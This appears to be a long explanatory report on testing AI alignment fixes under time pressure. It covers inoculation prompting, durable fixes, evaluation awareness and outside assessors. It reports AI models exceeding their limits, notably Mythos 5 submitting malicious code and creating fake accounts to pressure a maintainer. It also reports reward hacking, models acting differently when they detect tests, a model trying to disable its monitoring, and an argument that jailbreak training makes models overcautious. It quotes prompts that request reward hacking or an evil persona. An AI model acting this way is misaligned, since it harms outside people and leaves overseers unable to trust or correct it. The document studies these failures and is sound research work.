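Generating 730 answers should take no more than a few hours. Choosing the right prompt is harder, since nobody would think to ask about fishing trips without having seen the recipes. Developers have their own training data, so they could look for batches with an unusual subject or format and write matching test questions. At a large company, where many teams and outside suppliers contribute data, that would probably take a few weeks. Dubiński and colleagues also point to SURF, a tool that uses the structure of the training data to look for unintended behaviour.

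A similar gap has appeared in more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic gave a misaligned model chat-based safety training. The model stopped misbehaving in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misbehaviour remained in some tests where it worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. Anthropic later said that nearly all of its harmlessness training for Claude 4 consisted of chats without tools. When it added tools to that training and varied the system prompts, agents misbehaved substantially less, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. So the problem was fairly easy to reduce once someone had tested for it.

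The result of a safety test can also depend on the language used. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten AI agents and varied how many of them had safety instructions. As more agents were given the instructions, harmful group behaviour decreased in English but increased in Japanese. This is weaker evidence about training, because Fukui changed only the instructions, measured harm with a composite index, and found that the Japanese result did not hold for every model. But repeating an English test in a few other languages would take only days, so there is little reason to skip it.

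### Telling a model that bad behaviour is allowed

The third fix is *inoculation prompting*. During training, the developer adds an instruction that permits or even requests the bad behaviour, then removes the instruction before anyone uses the model.

In *reward hacking*, a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by writing a program that quits before the tests can fail it. If training rewards cheating that the instructions forbid, the model may learn to disregard what its developers want, whereas a model that cheats when the instructions allow it is still obeying them. One prompt used in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", followed by an explanation that this will help the developers find weaknesses in their tests.

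According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team found that the technique reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's training set-up, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models often still misbehaved when triggered by certain prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting model rarely misbehaved without a system prompt, but harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" triggered misbehaviour. These prompts had no such effect on the original model.

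In another experiment, researchers trained a model on 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, mixed in among 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same distinctive format as the 90 examples. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of answers when there was no system prompt. Repeating the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often led the models to answer as Hitler.

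By these figures, inoculation reduces the total number of Hitler answers if the exact prompt appears in fewer than about 31% of such conversations. Ordinary users would almost never type it, but someone trying to make the model misbehave could type it every time.

The effect varied a lot. When the researchers inoculated against the same persona with a different prompt, only instructions very close to that prompt brought the persona back.

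There are also reasons to expect less hidden misbehaviour in Claude than in these experiments. Anthropic's model learns from its own answers, whereas most of the experiments used answers written in advance or by another model. Under the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers 11.6% of the time when it had learned from its own answers, compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another model's. Anthropic's training also includes the model's written reasoning, and adding reasoning to DeepSeek-V3.1's training data helped to cut its rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Reward hacking is also a milder fault than posing as Hitler. But the experiments didn't include reinforcement learning, which Anthropic used, so they can't show how much misbehaviour is left in Claude.

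Dubiński and colleagues still think all three fixes may be worth using, provided developers know that a model can pass standard tests and still misbehave. That seems right, because a fix that removes most of the misbehaviour is valuable unless a developer sees the good score and stops looking for the rest.

Other researchers have found further limits. *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that none of the simple prompts it tested cleanly reduced misalignment after training on realistic reward hacks. Anthropic notes that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. *Shallow Beliefs* tested whether fine-tuning the model on artificial documents would give the same protection, and found that it did not prevent emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

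*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tries to remove the trigger by replacing the typed instruction with a trained label. In one test, none of 1,040 typed prompts put the model into the internal state that the label produces. The method removed the trigger in two of three models on a coding task, but it failed on two other tasks. In one of these, models trained with the label agreed with wrong answers more often than models trained with ordinary inoculation.

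A developer can check for this fault by rerunning its usual tests with the inoculation prompt, with paraphrases of it, and with the opposite instruction. That would probably take a day or two. The main results from MacDiarmid's team came from tests without the training prompt, so they didn't cover this risk. Anthropic may have run such a check without publishing it. If it didn't, using the technique in Claude was hasty by this report's definition, because the check is so quick. But there is no evidence that an alarming forecast was the reason for skipping it.

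### Fixes that wear off or damage ability

Developers usually keep training a model after a safety fix to teach it new skills, and if they publish the weights, anyone can train it further. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether fixes survive further training and how they affect the model's other abilities.

They taught two small models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, to cheat on multiple-choice questions. If the prompt contained a hint, such as a claim that a senior MIT researcher had chosen option E, the model picked that option even though it was wrong. The *exploit rate* is the share of questions the model gets right without the hint but answers with the planted option when the hint is there. The main fixes were:

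- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples that ignore the hint.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for the true answer and penalises the planted one.
- Unlearning, which pushes the model away from its cheating answers while training it to answer normally when there is no hint.
- PEARL, the researchers' own method. It is reinforcement learning in which some attempts begin partway through a cheating answer, so the model practises recovering.

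| Fix | GPT-OSS exploit rate | Qwen exploit rate | Qwen accuracy without hint | Qwen accuracy with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 71.9% | 46.8% | 9.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 3.9% | 47.4% | 45.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 74.8% | 25.1% | 1.3% |
| Unlearning | 44.7% | 0.6% | 39.5% | 0.7% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 1.6% | 49.7% | 48.1% |

Unlearning almost eliminated Qwen's cheating, so a developer who looked only at the exploit rate would choose it. But the model then answered fewer than 1% of the hinted questions correctly. It stopped cheating mainly because it could no longer give a coherent answer.

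Reinforcement learning worked on the larger model but caused the smaller one to collapse. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand prevented the collapse and reduced Qwen's exploit rate to 1.3%, though its accuracy without hints was only 40.8%. A technique that works on one model may therefore need retesting before it is used on another.

To see whether the fixes would last, He and colleagues trained the repaired models on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints. GPT-OSS's exploit rate nearly doubled in the versions repaired with supervised fine-tuning (from 5.9% to 11.1%) and reinforcement learning (from 6.6% to 12.4%), and it rose from 2.0% to 4.1% in the version repaired with PEARL. Qwen's rate rose only from 3.9% to 4.5% in the supervised fine-tuning version, but from 1.6% to 4.0% in the PEARL version. The extra training lowered the exploit rate to 5.2% in the version of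 Qwen that reinforcement learning had badly damaged.

Training on 2,000 examples of cheating did more damage. GPT-OSS's exploit rate rose to about 36% with either of the first two fixes and to 21.8% with PEARL. On Qwen, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL, although PEARL started with the lower exploit rate.

They also tried to repair emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-OSS gave harmful answers 29.5% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning cut this rate to 3.8%, reinforcement learning to 3.2% and PEARL to 1.0%. Training on a further 18,000 examples of insecure code raised the rate again to 14.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 6.3% after reinforcement learning, but it stayed below 2% with PEARL. The unrelated reasoning examples had hardly any effect this time.

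PEARL's results are promising, but they come from its inventors and from small models. Harmful answers were counted only on the standard questions and 48 similar ones, so the measurement is worth repeating with a coding prompt.

A developer can easily check whether a fix lasts by training a copy of the model on a few thousand ordinary examples, then repeating the original tests for misbehaviour and ability. This should take a day or two for models this small. It would take longer for a large commercial model, but its developer will usually train it further anyway and could repeat the tests after each stage.

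### Models that recognise a test

A fix can also change how a model behaves when it notices a test. In 2025 OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research studied training meant to stop models from *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims their developers don't share. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes anti-scheming training as only a partial remedy. It also mentions research in which suppressing the internal activity linked to test awareness made misbehaviour more common, which suggests some of the apparent improvement came from models recognising the test.

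The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced the same problem after an incident in July 2026. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

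AISI then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

| Company | Model | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
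| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Järviniemi and colleagues can't say with confidence whether Anthropic's training made the newer Claude models better behaved or better at spotting tests. The newer models look far safer than Mythos 5, but the possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs and much more often in theirs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

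A perfect score may mean little if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model never attacks in 100 runs but suspects a test in 90 of them. Only the other ten runs show what it does when it suspects nothing. With no attacks in those ten, the true attack rate in such situations could still be as high as 26%.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it believed the victims weren't real. Even so, its 32% attack rate shows the risk of relying on a single test, since Astra had made no attacks in OpenAI's own test.

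Asking a model what it would do doesn't reliably show how it will act during a task. AISI's researchers replayed the July incident with up to 16 added pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 increasingly answered, when questioned directly, that an attack would hurt a real person, but it kept attacking when they let it continue the task. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's alignment training may have carried over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks.

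Reading the model's reasoning helps, but it has limits. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments that the victim was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A monitor that accepted such reasoning would let the attack through.

A model can also recognise that it is being tested without saying so. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore distinguishes between a model mentioning a test unprompted and its ability to recognise one when asked. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 mentioned a test unprompted 2% of the time and recognised one when asked 45% of the time.

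In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six smaller models. They found patterns that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations moderately well, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had noticed a test. In two models whose training they could follow stage by stage, the internal distinction became clearer after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so developers may be unintentionally making models better at recognising tests. Training a model not to mention tests would be a poor solution, because penalising its visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

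Two kinds of test could expose this fault. A developer could suppress the internal activity linked to test awareness and see whether misbehaviour rises, which would probably take days for a team with full access to the model. It could also make the test so realistic that the model has few signs it is being tested. UK AISI tried this with three earlier Claude models and found no sabotage of research tasks, though it cautions that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. Realistic tests take longer to build. AISI published its results, which included the 100 exercises, about three months after the July incident.

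### Could protection against misuse distort other behaviour?

The blogger simeon_c (2026), in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, suspects that training models to resist jailbreaks has a serious side effect. He argues that making a model resist every possible trick could leave it "paranoid" about anything close to the forbidden subject, and that it might then work against people with legitimate requests. He wrote the post after his co-founder had trouble with AI agents that, in his view, had turned against their user.

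This is a hypothesis. His evidence is one incident and the observation that many recent cases of misbehaviour involved hacking or tests of hacking. But in those cases people give models powerful tools and a difficult goal, so misbehaviour would be easier to see whatever its cause. AISI's researchers suggest a different explanation for Mythos 5, that its training put too much weight on completing tasks, though they call their evidence indirect.

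He proposes three studies:

1. Give models a series of prompts that range from close to hacking to clearly unrelated, and measure misbehaviour at each distance. He predicts a steep rise near hacking.
2. Have AI companies estimate what share of recent serious cyberattacks used their models. If models from companies that keep their weights private were behind more than half, he would remove the hacking safeguards built into the models.
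3. Compare models that have different amounts of safety training, each with content filters ranging from none to very strict.

The prompt series would be the quickest, since outsiders could run it in a few weeks. Models might misbehave more on hacking tasks simply because those tasks are hard, so the series would need a comparison with another difficult subject that has no safeguards. The third study could show whether safeguards are the cause, but it would probably take months and need a developer's help to train the different versions. AISI's tests ran with the hacking filters switched off, and several models still attacked, so active filters can't be the only cause, though earlier training could still be one.

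The second study wouldn't answer the question because a count of successful attacks leaves out the ones that safeguards prevented. A high share could mean that the safeguards are useless or that most attackers prefer the best models.

His best guess is that companies should remove most safeguards against hacking, including filters that shut down an agent, and help defenders use AI more. For biological weapons, he would keep the separate classifiers and remove only the refusals trained into the model. He accepts that this would give unskilled attackers more help, and he wants experiments before anyone decides. Removing the safeguards before running them would be hasty, since a few weeks of testing could show whether his prediction is wrong.

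## How can people act fast on a warning without giving up testing?

Several of the checks that expose a bad alignment technique take only days or weeks, so even a developer in a hurry can usually run them. Whether the developer runs them depends a lot on what it prepared before the warning. The same is true of a health ministry with a new vaccine or a bank with a new software patch.

### Find out when the danger would come

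A decision-maker first has to use the overall forecast to estimate the chance that the danger will arrive during the test. Suppose an adviser forecasts a 30% chance of a cyberattack over the next year, and an adequate test of the defence takes six weeks. If the risk is the same every week, the chance of an attack during the test is 1 − 0.7^(6/52), or about 4%. If the attackers are waiting for an election next month, that chance could be nearly 30%. Using the one-in-six cut-off from the earlier made-up case, the decision-maker would test first at 4% but use the defence immediately at 30%.

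The adviser should also write down which observations would change the estimate, and by how much. This takes an afternoon. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, warn that disagreement over whether anyone has crossed a threshold can prevent joint action. The best triggers for action are therefore events everyone will recognise, such as a confirmed break-in.

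Even when nobody can estimate the timing of an attack well, a rough range may be enough to decide whether to test first. If testing first is right whenever the chance of an attack during the test is below one in six (about 17%), then it is right anywhere in a range of 1% to 10%.

### Approve the test in advance

To set up a clinical trial, researchers have to write a protocol, get ethical approval, sign up hospitals and build a database. They can do most of this before they know which drug they will test. REMAP-CAP, an international trial of treatments for severe pneumonia, already had rules for a pandemic in its protocol when COVID-19 appeared, and enrolled its first COVID-19 patient in early March 2020. New Zealand also saved time by testing the samurai wasp before the stink bug arrived.

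Keeping a trial ready costs money every year, and the emergency may never come. In a made-up example, readiness costs £2 million a year and an epidemic comes every 20 years, so readiness costs £40 million per epidemic. If it brings in an effective treatment eight weeks sooner, and the treatment saves 50 lives a week, each life saved costs £100,000. The plan also goes out of date unless someone renews the approvals and trains new staff.

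An AI developer can prepare by keeping tests that its training teams have never seen, saving a copy of each model before major changes, and agreeing on terms with outside assessors.

### Start with measures that people can undo

While a test runs, people can often reduce the danger with steps they can undo. A government can make a vaccine without injecting anyone, as critics of the 1976 swine flu campaign wanted, and an AI company can restrict who uses a model or which tools the model can use. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends setting thresholds before release. It also recommends keeping the ability to take over from the system, reduce its functions, return to an earlier version or shut it down.

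OpenAI used a measure of this kind with a model it had trained for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

A pause helps only if someone uses the time to test a fix, and people lose the model's benefits while it lasts. Restrictions also leave some dangers in place. For example, blocking public access doesn't stop a model from misbehaving inside the company, or a thief from using weights they have already copied.

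Many governments would struggle to impose such limits quickly. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how people deploy AI, or for reporting and sharing incidents.

### Learn from the first people who use the fix

When waiting would do too much harm, people can start using the fix and still collect evidence. A staged rollout, which starts with a small group and then widens, can catch common harms that appear quickly. If a patch crashes one computer in 100, installing it on 300 computers has a 95% chance of revealing the fault, and CrowdStrike's faulty update would have shown its fault after far fewer installations. But a staged rollout is a poor way to tell whether a fix works, because conditions may change as it widens. For example, if an epidemic is already fading, even a useless drug will seem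 to work.

Random assignment deals with that problem. Suppose that 3% of unprotected people will fall ill in the next month and a vaccine would cut this to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers need roughly

people in each group = 16 × average rate × (1 − average rate) ÷ difference²

which comes to 3,900. If 8,000 people need the vaccine and only 4,000 doses will arrive this month, a lottery is a fair way to share them out and also a large enough trial. Nobody waits any longer than the shortage would have made them wait anyway.

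Neither method detects harm that takes years to appear. Random assignment is also difficult when the fix spreads from those who have it to those who don't. Researchers can sometimes solve this by randomising whole villages instead of individuals, but a released predator may eventually reach every village.

### Fix the rules for stopping

People who have backed a fix tend to find reasons to continue, so it is best to agree on stopping rules before the results come in. These rules also reduce the risk that repeated checks will lead a team to mistake chance for a real effect. Suppose a team checks its results five times and stops as soon as it sees a difference that chance would produce only 5% of the time. Even if the fix does nothing, the team has about a 14% chance of finding such a difference at some point. One common rule reduces this risk by requiring a difference of about 4.6 standard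 errors at the first of five checks, falling to about 2.0 at the last.

If permission to use an untested fix has an expiry date, the fix's supporters must produce evidence to keep it. Without an expiry date, an official must take the fix away from people who have come to rely on it. Officials may still renew the permission out of habit, so the original decision should state the result that a renewal requires.

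Monitoring for rare harm works better if someone calculates beforehand how many cases to expect by chance. Suppose an average of four people a month among those who receive a fix would develop a certain disorder even without it. If officials investigate whenever they see nine or more cases in a month, chance alone will set off an investigation in about 2% of months. If the fix doubles the rate of the disorder, they have a 41% chance of noticing in any one month and 79% within three months. The calculation requires a count of everyone who received the fix, which American officials didn't have for hydroxychloroquine in 2020.

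### Let someone else judge the fix

The people who built a fix usually want it to work, and they know which tests it passes. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine their models and safety practices from inside the companies.

On 15 October Anthropic said it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the information and report their conclusions. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded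 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's announced terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Staff and time | Main subject | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks from Anthropic's AI systems, with access like that of its own risk teams | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them |
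| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers' controls | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

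OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce can publish which ones OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't restrain Anthropic, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can take back whatever authority it grants. He is right about authority, and METR can't stop a release. But METR has been willing to disagree in public, as it did over Anthropic's warning threshold. It also used its right to tell readers when Anthropic redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence.

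Outside assessors are therefore better at exposing a bad decision than at preventing one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have no influence on a company's decisions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, but that there is still no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see.

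### Six weeks to release

Suppose an evaluation finds that a new model tries to switch off its own monitoring in 12% of long coding tasks. Engineers retrain the model with a new method, and it then does this in none of 200 runs. The company plans to release the model in six weeks.

The developer can put off most of the danger by delaying the model's release, whereas a health ministry can't delay an epidemic. Delay costs money and postpones the model's benefits, but it doesn't leave the public exposed to this model. The main exception is use inside the company, so the developer should restrict the model's access to important internal systems on the first day.

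The company should then write down what result would justify release, and give two copies of the model to people who didn't work on the fix. The copies are identical except that only one has had the new training. The times below are rough estimates for a company that has prepared.

| Check | When | Can it finish before release? |
|---|---|---|
| New tests that the fix's developers haven't seen, run on both copies | Weeks 1–3 | Yes |
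| Replaying past users' requests | Weeks 2–3 | Yes |
| Retesting after further training | Weeks 2–4 | Yes |
| Limited release with restricted permissions | Weeks 5–6 | Yes, for common failures |
| Outside investigation of how training shaped the model | About 3–4 months | No |
| Watching for failures that need months of use | Months | No |
| Trying the method on the next generation of models | When that model exists | No |

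Running the new tests on the untreated copy shows whether they can detect the problem. If the untreated copy misbehaves in 10% of runs and the treated copy in 2%, the method works, though less well than the original zero suggested. If the untreated copy misbehaves in only one run out of 300, the tests rarely provoke the behaviour, so a clean result for the treated copy is weak evidence that the method works.

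Companies already give testers something close to this comparison. Before it released GPT-5, OpenAI let some outside groups test models with and without safety measures, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). In June 2026, METR received both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version (METR, 2026). But removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily undo a particular piece of training, so the developer has to save a copy of the model before applying the fix.

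Detecting rare failures takes many more runs. If the treated copy behaves well in 300 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 clean runs. If each run took an hour and 100 ran at a time, this would take twelve and a half days. That fits the schedule, but the results would be misleading if the model recognised the tests.

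Replaying real requests can help people test quickly. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how OpenAI runs earlier conversations through a new model, with privacy protections, to estimate how it will behave after launch. The method exposed one form of misbehaviour before release and made models less likely to detect that they were in a test. For coding agents, OpenAI simulates the tools so that nothing affects a live system. However, past conversations can't include tasks that only the new model can attempt, and the model may be most dangerous on those tasks.

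The company needs to retest the fix after further training because fixes can wear off, as some did in the experiments on cheating models. If this one does, the company needs to repeat the tests after every update.

A limited release can then find failures that were missed in the laboratory. Suppose the model handles 20,000 real tasks a day for a week and tries to disable its monitoring in one out of 10,000. It will make about 14 attempts. If the monitors catch half of them, the company is almost certain to see at least one. Those attempts involve real customers, though, so a limited release is suitable only if a single failure would do little damage, which rules out using one to find out whether a model will help someone build a biological weapon.

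Six weeks is too short for a full outside investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent more than eleven weeks on its assessment, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, but it covers only the quality of OpenAI's tests. Transluce announced its agreement on 13 November and expected to start in early December, so a developer that began looking for assessors after the evaluation could lose half of its six weeks before they arrived.

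Outsiders who see only the finished model can also miss the cause of a problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Assessors already inside the company could at least review the new tests in time. If they worked under Transluce's terms, they couldn't publish anything about the model before its release, but they could give their full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

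By the end of week four, the company should have enough evidence to decide on a release. If the treated copy passes the new tests and stays well behaved after further training, a limited release is reasonable. If the new tests still provoke the behaviour, the company should postpone the release or leave out the tools that make the behaviour dangerous. In either case, permission to use the model widely could expire after four months unless the outside investigation has finished and found nothing serious.

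### Plans for the wrong emergency

Preparation can go badly wrong if planners expect the wrong danger. Influenza topped the British government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the government, in its preparations, didn't anticipate how people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Similarly, terrorism accounted for 12 of the 15 scenarios that the US government used to plan for emergencies in the 2000s.

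They propose that governments build general abilities instead of planning for one predicted crisis. Their method starts with a varied set of possible AI crises, including deliberate and accidental ones. Experts then ask which actions each crisis would require, such as cutting off a model's computing power, and whether a competent government could improvise them in time. Actions that help in many scenarios get priority, even if nobody knows which scenario is likely.

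In a pilot, the team judged that governments would need to prepare 12 of 13 such abilities in advance. Coordination between institutions ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. This ranking is tentative because the pilot covered only 13 of 65 abilities and the researchers made the ratings themselves, with at most two ratings per case. But two of their suggestions are easy enough to adopt anyway. Governments could choose a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and check that it has working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators.

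Trials can be flexible in the same way, as RECOVERY was. REMAP-CAP's pandemic rules didn't depend on which virus arrived, so they were much more useful than a detailed plan for giving one vaccine would have been.

### Tests that never end

People can also demand more testing as a way to block a fix. Biologists who spent years seeking permission to release a carefully tested wasp in Hawaii had good reason to complain. One remedy is to ask anyone who wants another test which result would change their decision. If no plausible result would, the test has no value for that decision and should not delay it.

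Tests also need a deadline and a default for late or unclear results. The default should usually be limited use if people can easily withdraw the fix. If they can't withdraw it, the default should usually be to wait, unless the danger during the wait is severe. Setting the default early makes it harder for opponents of a fix to stall and for its supporters to skip the test.

### Rivals that won't wait

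An AI company may object that a competitor will release a similar model while the company is still testing. The objection is weak for checks that fit into the six weeks, since the company can run them while it prepares the launch, but serious for an investigation that would take four months. Mengesha and colleagues point out that companies under commercial pressure tend to abandon voluntary restraint, and that Anthropic's policy now makes any slowdown depend on whether its rivals take measures that others can verify.

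Outside assessors could provide some of that verification. METR has staff at Anthropic and plans assessments at OpenAI, so it could in principle confirm that both companies were keeping a promise to test, without revealing either one's secrets to the other. Its current agreements may not allow this, and assessors couldn't check a competitor that refused to admit them. Governments could make the arrangement more durable. EconoTimes reports that by 15 December, Anthropic aims to propose ways governments might support assessors' funding, access and independence.

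A rival's haste is often a weak reason to skip tests. If a competitor releases a dangerous model, releasing another usually doesn't protect anyone from the first. The exception is a model that helps defenders, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. Delaying that model could leave people exposed, but the developer can reduce the risk by giving it to a small group of defenders while testing continues.
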